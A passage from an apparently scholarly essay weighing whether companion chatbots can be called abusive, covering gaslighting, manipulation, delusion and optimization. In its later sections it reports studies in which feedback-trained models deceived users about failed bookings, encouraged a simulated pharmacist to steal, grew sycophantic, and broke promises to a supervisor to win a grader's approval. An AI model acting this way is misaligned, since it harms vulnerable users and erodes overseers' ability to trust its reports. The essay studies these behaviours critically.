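Stark's account of sexual inequality doesn't fit companies and their users neatly either. Huntington cites an estimate that about 60% of companion users are men. Muldoon and Parke argue that many companions follow the pattern of the "smart wife", who is caring, always available and never difficult. So many users deal with a simulated woman who serves them, in a product whose maker has power over them. One can object to both, but Stark's theory was about men who use women's inferior position to control them. Defenders of the view that the company is the controlling party would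 have to substitute the inequality between a company and its customers, which is real but doesn't make customers dependent on the company for housing or childcare.

### From keeping users to dominating them

A company isn't an abuser just because it intends to keep its customers, since nearly every company that sells subscriptions intends the same. A gym, for example, wants to keep its members and may even profit from those who never come.

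A profit motive doesn't rule out domination, however. An employer who confiscates migrant workers' passports may want only cheap labour, but he still dominates them because he gets it by removing their ability to leave. Many husbands who control their wives presumably also want something ordinary, such as money, housework or sex. Someone dominates another person if he makes them subordinate to get what he wants, whether or not he enjoys it.

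Suppose a company tests two goodbye messages for its companion chatbot, "See you tomorrow" and "You're leaving already?" The second keeps 5% more users subscribed after a month, so the company adopts it. At this point it intends only to keep customers. Then its support staff report that some users have begun cancelling plans with friends to avoid hurting the chatbot. If the company keeps the message anyway, it is knowingly profiting from their dependence, and the phrase "knowingly undertaken" starts to apply. If it then instructs the model to criticize users' friends because isolated users stay longer, it is isolating users deliberately, and it would be reasonable to say that it intends to dominate them, whatever its managers feel about them.

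The public evidence doesn't clearly show that companies intend to dominate their users. XiaoIce's developers optimized it for engagement, and Kentucky alleges that Character.AI put engagement before children's wellbeing. According to Muldoon and Parke, Luka aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people with childhood trauma, which suggests that it knew who was likely to become attached. But the way Luka removed and then partly restored erotic role-play looks more like improvisation than strategy. Internal documents might show that a company studied users' isolation and pursued it. Without them, it is plausible that some companies knowingly profit from dependence, but much harder to establish that they intend to dominate users.

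Defenders of this view can avoid the problem of intent by defining domination differently. For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. A slave with a kind master is still dominated. A company that can overnight change the chatbot someone confides in most arguably has this power, whatever its managers intend. But an email provider that can close an account without appeal has some of the same power. Domination in this sense is a reason to limit what companies may do to their users, but it is far from enough to show that they are abusers.

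Many heavy users better fit a pattern from a study of 147 divorcing mothers, which Stark and Hester discuss. The researchers wanted to distinguish coercive control from other kinds of control, and most often found "constraint through commitment", in which spouses restricted themselves or each other to preserve the marriage and raise the children as convention expected. In a smaller group, husbands used those conventions to take away their wives' freedom. A man who stays in every evening because he has promised his chatbot companion a conversation seems closer to the first group. His constraint may still be bad for him, particularly as the companion gives up nothing in return and its maker benefits from the promise.

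### When a partner uses the AI

A person can also use a chatbot to control someone else. A jealous man, for example, might secretly set up his wife's companion app to contradict her memories. This case requires no argument about corporate intentions, because the man himself wants obedience, knows whom he is jealous of, and can punish her when he gets home. Beckwith and colleagues describe technology-facilitated coercive control, in which abusers use text messages, social media, GPS and online monitoring. An AI agent could do much of this work, since it can send messages and carry out tasks for its user.

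Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, tested whether an agent would help with 110 prompts, balanced between those from people trying to manipulate someone and those from people trying to protect themselves. One asks for help keeping someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. In another, a person who thinks someone is trying to isolate them asks what to do. The harder prompts involve stages, such as remembering a target's weaknesses or scheduling follow-ups, each of which can pass for ordinary relationship advice.

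The agent ran on Llama 3.2, a fairly small open model, with simulated tools. A second model graded its replies, partly for tactics taken from Stark's work. Tan and colleagues then added a filter designed for relationships, which replaced risky replies with safer ones. Compared with a general safety instruction, the filter raised the refusal rate for manipulative requests by 33.6 percentage points and the rate of protective answers to potential victims by 39.1 points. The grader found no harmful help in the filtered replies, but the filter used the grader's scores to decide what to block, which makes this result less impressive. The study doesn't show how often abusers use such agents.

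The test labels each prompt as coming from a manipulator or a victim, but in real use the agent has only the user's account. Stark complained that the English offence of coercive control lets men claim they were controlling a partner to "protect" her. A man who believes he is protecting his wife could ask an agent to help him keep her safe from a bad influence, and his request might look much like one from a worried friend.

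## The view that other concepts describe the harm better

"Abuse" is the right word when a jealous man uses an AI agent to control his wife, but some scholars think it is the wrong word for most other harms from chatbots because it hides how they come about. In a typical story of abuse, one person wears down another who wants something different. Chatbots mostly build on ideas the user brings. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and it helped him turn the question into a delusion. Someone looking for an abuser may overlook the user's part in this, and may not suspect a chatbot that is never unkind.

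Scholars have proposed several replacement concepts. The case of Sewell Setzer is a good test of them because writers with quite different theories cite it. Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after a Character.AI persona urged him to come home to her.

### A delusion that two parties build

*Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) starts from another case. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, meaning to kill the Queen. He was psychotic and believed he was a Sith assassin, a *Star Wars* villain. In the preceding weeks he had told all this to Sarai, his chatbot girlfriend on Replika. Sarai called his plan "very wise". When he asked whether it still loved him knowing he was an assassin, it answered, "Absolutely I do."

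People usually say that an AI hallucinates when it gives them false information. Osler argues that people can also hallucinate with it. She relies on the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that a person's thinking can extend to the things they think with. In the standard example, a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps addresses in a notebook that arguably works as part of his memory. If Otto uses a chatbot instead, and it invents a museum and shows him a picture of himself there, his false memory is spread across him and the chatbot. In Chail's case the false belief was his own, but Sarai stored it, added to it and approved of it.

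Osler thinks chatbots are so seductive partly because they can give approval, which a notebook can't. People check what is real by asking each other, as when someone with tinnitus asks a partner whether they can hear the ringing too. Chail's chatbot, Sarai, seemed to give him that kind of confirmation. Psychiatrists have long noticed that patients often don't act on their delusions, and Osler speculates that Sarai's approval helped Chail to act on his, though one case can't establish that.

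In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret described *folie à deux*, a shared delusion in which one person's false belief spreads to someone close to them, typically when one dominates the other and nobody outside corrects them. The paper *Technological folie à deux* describes a similar process as a loop between user and chatbot. The user states a belief, the chatbot validates it, and the validated belief becomes part of the text that shapes the next reply. *Speaking to No One* (2026) describes the same loop without assuming that the chatbot believes anything.

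*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the comparison to *folie à deux* may be "more figurative than accurate", because it attributes psychosis to software. It also notes that the current diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. It is also unclear who would be infecting whom, because in the original cases the delusion started with the person who was ill, which would often make the user the source and the chatbot the follower. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) argues that researchers need to fit statistical models to real chat logs to find out whether the user and the chatbot influence each other.

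This account captures something about Sewell's case that "abuse" misses. He and the persona shared the idea of "home", and the persona could go along with it without malice. But according to Kevin Roose's article, Sewell knew that the persona wasn't a real person, and a boy can be in love and suicidal without being deluded. Osler uses "delusion" loosely enough to include him, but also to include someone who gets a chatbot to agree that a break-up was all the other person's fault. The account can accommodate his attachment, since Osler stresses that users experience the chatbot as a companion. It fits betrayal less well, because if the false belief belongs to the two of them jointly, it is hard to say that one wronged the other.

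Osler also gives a reason to doubt that better fact-checking will solve the problem. If she asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault, Claude treats the story as true and offers advice. A chatbot usually has no way to check what users say about their own families.

### Fiction that leaks

If Sewell knew the persona wasn't real, he was in some ways like a person who cries over a novel. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (Voinea, Register and colleagues, 2026) develops this comparison. Its title alludes to the Goethe novel that people linked to a series of suicides after 1774. The paper uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory, which compares fiction to children's make-believe. When children play doctors, a cup can be a stethoscope, and everyone playing treats it as one. A novel is a prop for the imagination in the same way, and so is a chatbot's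 text. Users can therefore have strong feelings without believing anything false. One woman who had set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo said she didn't "actually believe he's real", but that his effects on her life were real.

Unlike a novel, this prop responds to its user. Leo invented two other lovers for himself, building on a fantasy that the woman had described. Voinea and colleagues conclude that the maker of such a prop bears more responsibility than a novelist, even though Goethe chose every word of his book and no company chose Leo's lovers. They hold that people are responsible for harm from their creations if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. Goethe couldn't watch his readers or alter the copies they had bought, whereas a game studio can observe its players and issue updates, and an AI company can monitor individual conversations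 and intervene during them.

Companies also make the fiction "leaky", in the paper's term. The persona writes in what looks like an ordinary messaging app, remembers earlier conversations and says that it missed the user. These features make it foreseeable that some people, especially children, will lose track of what is fictional. On this account, a company can therefore be responsible for a death that nobody there intended. If grave harms keep recurring despite serious safeguards, the company may have to withdraw the product.

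In Sewell's case, this is an advantage over the abuse concepts because nobody has to attribute motives to the persona or decide whether anyone at Character.AI wanted him isolated. One can instead ask whether the company could have foreseen that a teenager would talk to a character about suicide, and whether it could have interrupted the scene.

Voinea and colleagues would have the company monitor intimate conversations for signs of distress, but critics who see the company as the controlling party object to its recording them. A company could monitor conversations without keeping everything, but it would need to know something about a conversation to step in.

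The fiction account also doesn't explain betrayal well. A reader can be angry with Tolstoy for killing Anna Karenina, but Anna can't betray the reader. If users felt betrayed when Replika's maker removed erotic role-play, the feeling was presumably not just make-believe. A defender of the account can best reply that the company betrayed them. That seems right, but it is an ordinary complaint about a broken promise, and the theory of make-believe adds little to it.

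### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Neither account does much to explain what was wrong with the persona's messages themselves. One could call them manipulative, but many definitions of manipulation require the manipulator to hide what they are doing or intend to trick the victim. The philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the first requirement in *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), using an example from Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York tells her, "If you go, your mother and I will be sick with fear!" This guilt trip can work even when it is obvious.

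Klenk (2024) also rejects the second requirement in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. Suppose a website owner uses software that tests several designs and automatically adopts the most effective one. That design may be a dark pattern, even though the owner never meant to trick anyone. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective but whose method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. He first called such influence "careless" but later changed the term to "indifferent" because, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, "careless" wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy. He allows that in automated systems a function can take the place of an aim. For example, a button that offers the next video has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not they have any reason to.

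The father's warning resembles what the persona wrote when Sewell mentioned suicide, "I would die if I lost you." The father may be sincere, and the persona's line may have been a clumsy attempt to keep the boy alive. On Klenk's view, the question is why the chatbot produced this line rather than another. If its design favoured whatever keeps users attached, the line could be manipulative even though it discouraged suicide. That verdict is harder to reach using the abuse concepts, which focus on what an abuser gains from a threat.

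Klenk notes that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or an innocent remark, so we have to know how a message came about to tell whether it is manipulative. This makes it hard to identify manipulation from a transcript.

Klenk's definition may cover too much. He criticizes a rival theory because it threatens to count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, but his own may do the same, since people choose interview clothes largely for their effect. He could answer that a suit gives the employer a reason, by showing that the candidate takes the job seriously. It is harder to say what reason a companion chatbot's joke or cheerful "good morning" reveals. If much of what a friendly chatbot writes is manipulative, we can't use the label to identify which users are in trouble without also knowing how often the manipulation happens and what it has done to their lives. A single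 message can be manipulation on this view, so the definition doesn't take into account Sewell's months with the persona or his love for her.

### Harmful traits of a product

Knox and colleagues start from a trait of the product that could do harm, then draw a graph linking it to its possible causes and effects. They analyse four traits in detail and discuss fourteen more briefly. The persona Sewell talked to is an example of "high attachment anxiety", in which the companion behaves like an insecure partner, sending needy messages and reacting badly when the user mentions other people. For comparison, they describe a companion that tells the user to enjoy an evening with friends. The possible causes of the trait include training text full of jealous lovers, optimization for engagement, the wish to make a character believable, and users who choose possessive characters. The effects include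 reduced autonomy and worse relationships with other people, and in Sewell's case the trait apparently contributed to his death.

An engineer could do much more with these causes than with the word "abuse", because each suggests a different remedy. For example, removing jealous lovers from the training text won't help much if users write the jealousy into the persona themselves. Knox and colleagues also cover harms that involve no mistreatment. One Replika user stopped talking to a companion, at least for a day, out of distress about what would happen to the companion if the user could no longer be there. The relevant trait is that the relationship has no natural end.

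A trait is a lasting tendency, so this approach captures the repeated pattern better than Klenk's does. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that many of the arrows are speculative. A more basic weakness is that listing traits separately can hide their combined effect. A possessive message is much harder to laugh off from a chatbot that has been adoring for months than from a new one. The approach also treats the user's sense that someone let him down as just one more kind of distress.

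Knox and colleagues blame the design rather than the persona, but they still describe software in terms drawn from human relationships. The trait name "attachment anxiety" comes from the psychology of how people bond, and they also use "love bombing", which means overwhelming someone with affection early on.

### What stretching the words could cost

In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way psychology's concepts of harm, including abuse, bullying and trauma, have expanded outwards to new kinds of case and downwards to milder ones. Applying "gaslighting" to chatbots extends it to a new kind of case, and applying it to Bing's quarrel about the year 2022 arguably extends it to a milder one as well. Haslam doesn't think all concept creep is a mistake. The recognition that abuse can be emotional was an example of it. But he warns that it can turn everyday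 troubles into pathology and encourage people to see themselves as powerless victims.

The philosopher Ditte Marie Munch-Jurisic describes a more specific danger in *Are you gaslighting me?*. She argues that repeated gaslighting can leave people so used to expecting it that they hear it in any challenge to what they say. Her main example is Simone de Beauvoir, who as a student spent three hours defending her moral theory against Jean-Paul Sartre and came away unsure whether she could think at all. Kate Abramson lists this as a case of gaslighting, but Munch-Jurisic points out that Beauvoir herself didn't see it that way. Beauvoir had found out that some of her ideas were confused, and her future now seemed harder but more real. If she had dismissed Sartre as a gaslighter, she would have missed both the discovery and this new sense of her future.

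Munch-Jurisic doesn't blame people for the habit, which protects them in places where gaslighting is common. Her two main examples come from a memoir and a novel, so they show that the mistake is possible but not how often people make it. The mistake could still do harm with chatbots. Brooks needed Gemini to tell him that his theory was almost certainly false. A user who has learned that chatbots gaslight people has an excuse to ignore such a message, and may go back to the chatbot that agrees with him.

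Applying the term to chatbots could also affect people with violent partners. Evan Stark argued for decades that control can be dangerous even when no single incident looks serious. If "coercive control" also covers an app that sends sad messages, a police officer might take a victim's call less seriously. This is a guess, and wider use could instead make the idea more familiar. But living with a violent partner is different from using such an app. Rosanna Ramos, one of the users whom Voinea and colleagues mention, turned to chatbots while she was in an abusive relationship. Someone in her position can delete the chatbot without fearing what it will do to her.

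Calling a chatbot an abuser also treats it as someone who could have behaved better. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that treating chatbots as moral agents offends the user's own dignity. They compare it to the legend of Incitatus, the horse Caligula wanted to make consul. Senators who deferred to the horse would have humiliated themselves by recognizing the authority of something that couldn't recognize theirs. Someone who complains of abuse is asking for a sincere acknowledgement, but a chatbot can only produce the words of one. The argument is harsh on lonely people, because it implies that they fail to respect themselves even when a companion chatbot does them good, although van der Rijt and colleagues also blame the designers who make chatbots seem human.

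*Missing the human in AI* (Monti, Grünloh and Worthington, 2026) proposes "dehumanisation" as the name for the harm, because Replika encourages people to care for something that can't care back. The three researchers kept diaries of about two weeks with the app. All of them knew how language models work, yet one briefly wondered whether the app was being sarcastic, and another had to resist writing "she". If even researchers with this knowledge find it hard not to see the app as a person, warnings about "abusive chatbots" could strengthen that illusion in other users.

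### What users gain from the words

Defenders of the abuse vocabulary can accept much of this and reply that the replacement terms would mean little to a user in trouble. Many people would more easily recognize their own life in a description of a partner who sulks whenever they see their friends than in terms like "distributed delusion" or "indifference to revealing reasons".

Miranda Fricker uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for the disadvantage people face when their society lacks the concepts to make sense of what is happening to them. Her best-known example is sexual harassment, which women endured long before activists named it in the 1970s. Munch-Jurisic agrees that the term "gaslighting" can help people understand their experience when it is accurate. The vocabulary of abuse also comes with practical knowledge from survivors, who know that someone can love a person who is bad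 for them, that leaving may take several attempts, and that shame keeps people quiet. This knowledge could help a user who is embarrassed to be grieving over an app, and it addresses the attachment and betrayal that the proposed replacement concepts describe poorly.

The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from people whose abusers were human, such as Paige Sweet's interviewees, who were relieved to learn the word "gaslighting". Chatbot users may need a different kind of support. A domestic-abuse helpline can help someone plan an escape from a dangerous partner, but a user who is becoming manic needs a doctor. The usual warning signs of abuse would probably not have alerted Brooks, since ChatGPT praised him for three weeks. The vocabulary is likely to help people whose companion chatbots are possessive or cruel, but it could falsely reassure people whose chatbots flatter them. A warning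 for both groups might work better if it described particular experiences, such as feeling guilty about logging off or no longer checking the chatbot's claims with anyone else.

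## Which features of abuse optimization can produce without an intention

A user can end up feeling guilty about logging off even though nobody intended that. A manager who compares two goodbye messages and keeps the one that makes users stay longer has at least made a choice. Training can select the same message without anyone reading either one.

### A toy calculation

In a toy example with invented numbers, a chatbot has only two replies to a user who says goodnight. The plain one, "Sleep well", scores 1. The guilt-inducing one, "So you're leaving me alone again?", scores 3, perhaps because more people write back. Each reply has a weight, and the chatbot chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. The guilt-inducing reply starts with a 1% share.

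Each round of training multiplies a reply's weight by exp(0.5 × score). This factor is about 1.65 for the plain reply and 4.48 for the guilt reply, so the guilt reply's weight relative to the plain reply's grows by a factor of 2.72 per round. The guilt reply's share reaches 17% after three rounds, 60% after five and 92% after seven.

The rule contains two scores and nothing that represents harm, loneliness or domination. It would work the same way if the replies were two jokes. The result does depend on two assumptions. First, the guilt reply must start with some weight, because the rule multiplies weights and a weight of zero would stay zero. A language model gets that starting weight from training text in which lovers sulk. Second, the guilt reply must score higher. Whether it does depends on how people respond, which researchers have tested in farewell experiments.

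Now suppose that the score depends on a cue, such as whether a user has mentioned living alone. The guilt reply scores 3 with the 2% of users who have, but it annoys everyone else and scores 0 with them. If the rule uses the same weights for everyone, the guilt reply averages 0.06, far below the plain reply, and dies out. If the rule keeps separate weights for each group, then after seven rounds the guilt reply has a 92% share among the people who live alone and about 0.03% among the rest, or roughly 1.9% of all farewells. An auditor who read 100 farewells at random would expect to find about two guilt replies, compared with one before training.

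### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether something similar happens with a real language model. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked with users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10 as those users would. They treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to favour the first kind over the second.

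They ran this in four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in all of them within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, users described an urge to gamble, steal, take drugs or become violent, and gave high ratings to encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed, which they couldn't see. The model learned to tell them that it had made the booking, or to talk them out of the trip.
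- Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- Users asked political questions and liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model told her, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings", and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

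Most people don't reward advice like that, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Only some users, described in their background notes as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The others were described as independent and wanted sound advice. Even when the exploitable users were just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour and to treat everyone else properly.

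A follow-up experiment suggests that the model didn't need to recognize weakness, as an abuser might, to target exploitable users. The researchers removed the notes about gullibility, so the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. When half the users were exploitable, the model learned to target the ones who liked red, and did so faster than it had with the notes. Williams and colleagues think the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful. In another version, the opening messages were identical and the model could tell users apart only by how they answered. It behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

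The safeguards worked only in part. Williams and colleagues found that making standard safety examples up to 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm. They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to notice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved models' scores on these tests even where the harmful behaviour remained.

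The experiment is limited because the researchers invented the users who reward bad advice, so the 2% is an assumption about the population. Williams and colleagues accept that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the result requires only a small minority of real users to give this kind of feedback, which seems plausible because people like to hear that their plans are good. The short conversations are a more important limit for coercive control. The model exchanged one or two messages with each user, and when the researchers tried up to ten, the training became unstable. The study therefore supports the claim that optimization can produce targeted bad advice, but it can't show that optimization produces a months-long pattern that takes over someone's life.

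Later work has extended the result to other settings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users, and harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons. Some of the increases were tiny. For one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The clearest rise was in made-up claims in one model's social-media posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. Real people who were shown some of the sales pitches preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training on simulated people can thus make a model more persuasive to real ones, although this doesn't show that the misleading pitches were the ones that worked.

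### What real users have rewarded

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract heart emojis, which users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the product a week or two later. In a test with live users, the version trained most strongly to attract hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it did worse on Meta's measures of helpfulness and safety.

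Han and colleagues found that too much of this training made the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so an affectionate goodbye was an easy way to get one. Nobody at Meta wanted this repetition, but it arose in a real model through the same kind of selection that produced the guilt reply in the toy example. The goodbyes, however, let the user leave. Rewarding hearts at the end of a chat and rewarding one more message can push a chatbot in opposite directions, so the developer's choice between them matters a great deal.

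The best-known case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

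OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it before launch. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, a decision it later described as the wrong call. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after the rollout finished.

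This account comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the episode as an accident. But the company admits overriding its testers, which makes the rest more credible. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the account can't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. It is still good evidence that feedback from ordinary users can help push a widely used model towards encouraging people's anger and impulses, against the company's written guidance. Sycophancy evidently didn't disappear when that version was withdrawn, because Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi afterwards, in May, and another version told him he was sane and brilliant.

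OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted a few days earlier, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, that would be 10 million people.

### Tests for machine intention

In all these cases the behaviour could be mere habit. The chatbot in the toy example uses the guilt reply 92% of the time without aiming at anything. An abuser who seeks control has a goal, and people disagree about what a machine would need to have one.

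The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has them. For example, it is much easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and asking what a good player would do than by tracing its circuits. By this permissive standard, a companion chatbot wants its user to stay if that assumption predicts its messages better than, for instance, the assumption that it is only continuing the conversation in character.

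The two assumptions are hard to separate. Someone could have predicted many of Sydney's messages to Kevin Roose by assuming that it wanted him to leave his wife. But we can predict a jealous character in a play the same way, though the actor may not be jealous. Dennett's approach seems to find the desire in the persona. The underlying model will produce a contented friend just as easily if someone changes its instructions.

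Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a more exact test. On their definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent once it was also guaranteed to produce that outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother, so she intends their growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend its destruction.

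Researchers can apply a version of this test by observing behaviour alone. Suppose a companion chatbot keeps criticizing a user's friends. A researcher could tell it that the user has bought a lifetime subscription and will talk to it every evening, whoever else she sees. If the criticism stops, it was probably a way of keeping her, but if it continues, it looks more like a pattern learned from the training text.

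Ward and colleagues also hold that an agent intends the means to its ends. On their definition, Gregory intends his wife's self-doubt even though he only wants the jewels, and a system that undermined its users' self-trust to keep them using it would also intend their loss of self-trust.

When they tried the test on GPT-4, some results were sensible. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call emergency services and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. In another trial, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a yellow fruit, continued after the user said "apple", and stopped after the user said "banana". One line of instructions was enough to create this aim, so writing "never let him leave" into a persona could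 presumably create a more harmful one.

In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test absurdly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request sound more dangerous. The test can also be too easy to pass. A thermostat that stays off in a warm room passes a simple version. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural test covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more suitable the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

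*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) would require more of a machine. It describes manipulation by AI in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do anything that raises its reward in training, so the toy chatbot has an incentive to make people feel guilty. A system has intent only if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. The toy chatbot doesn't plan, so it has no intent.

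Covertness depends on what the user fails to notice. A user can see a guilt trip, but probably not the scoring that selected it. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some concealment, while *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), like Klenk, treats guilt trips as a counterexample to that requirement. Judging harm again requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to measure intent, but they want to keep it as a criterion because, without it, a harmful message that a system sent once at random would count as manipulation.

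The model that Williams and colleagues trained is a difficult case for this definition. They let it write private notes before it answered, and the notes often looked like planning. Some expressed a willingness to deceive the user, nearly always with the excuse that it was for the user's own good, which controlling husbands also give. But earlier studies had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent.

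Costa (2026), in *The Ghost in the Grammar*, objects to looking for machine intentions at all. Drawing on Nietzsche's critique of language, Costa argues that grammar misleads us. A sentence needs a subject and a verb, so we write that the chatbot made a user feel guilty and then start to wonder what it wanted, but nothing in the machine corresponds to the agent that the grammar suggests. This is a good warning about words like "jealous" or "spiteful". It has less force against saying that a chatbot has a functional aim, because that is only a claim about how its behaviour would change in different circumstances. That claim can turn out to be false, so it isn't just a product of grammar.

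### Evidence that training can instil an aim

The best evidence that training can produce a functional aim comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They studied whether models come to pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

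This is hard to detect, because a model that optimizes for the grader's approval behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Telling the model that the grader rewards something else doesn't help much, since it may recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

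Each copy then faced a coding task that it needed a certain file-editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

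Højmark and colleagues ran similar tests in which various authorities disagreed about harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The models increasingly followed the grader as training continued. Their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't simply become more impressionable.

This is roughly the difference between an aim and a habit. A model with a habit of breaking promises would break them regardless of what it predicted the grader would reward. The late version changed its behaviour to match what it predicted would score well, which fits the definition of a functional aim. The evidence is limited to one training run of one family of models, without safety training and mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in two other models that had learned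 to cheat on coding tests, though it was much weaker in one.

The o3 versions also had the wrong aim for a charge of abuse, since they pursued the grader's approval rather than users' obedience or isolation. Showing an aim of controlling people would require a companion chatbot whose grader rewarded keeping users, and evidence that the chatbot's beliefs about what keeps users guided how it treated them. If researchers found that, Dennett's view and Ward and colleagues' definition would both support saying that the chatbot sought to keep its users. Abramson's defenders could still say that it had no desire to keep them.

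### Contempt, betrayal and blame

Some features of abuse would be missing even then. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that if someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident or out of contempt, but if he did it out of contempt, you will also resent him. Someone who has been in an abusive relationship has suffered both from what her partner did and from what it showed about his view of her.

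Contempt involves a judgment that a person matters little. When a Character.AI persona allegedly called a user "a whale", the words were contemptuous and may have hurt as much as they would have from a classmate. The toy rule can resemble contempt because it gives no weight to the user's interests, but a person shows contempt by disregarding interests he knows about, and the rule contains no information about the user's interests.

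Someone who believes in functional aims could reply that a large language model does represent the user's interests, since it can describe them accurately when she asks. If it then acts against them, it might have contempt in a functional sense. But it is hard to find behaviour that would reveal a low opinion of her. The model may write her an adoring message next if that scores better, and it would write the same insult to anyone who gave it the same cues.

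Betrayal requires someone who owed you loyalty. When versions of o3 made a promise and broke it, their behaviour looked like betrayal. A human colleague who broke the same promise to a supervisor would have betrayed her, because the promise gave her a claim on him that he understood and could have honoured. A model's promise probably doesn't create such a claim. A user may still reasonably rely on it, as she would on a weather forecast, and be badly let down.

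An abuser deserves blame because he could have seen why he should stop and acted on it. Chatbots also respond to objections, as ChatGPT eventually did with Brooks, but blaming someone means more than correcting him. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update to repair a product, not because the model deserved it. A future system might understand its conduct well enough for blame to make sense. Being shaped by optimization wouldn't rule this out, since people are shaped by their upbringing and can still be blamed.

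### When the developer knows

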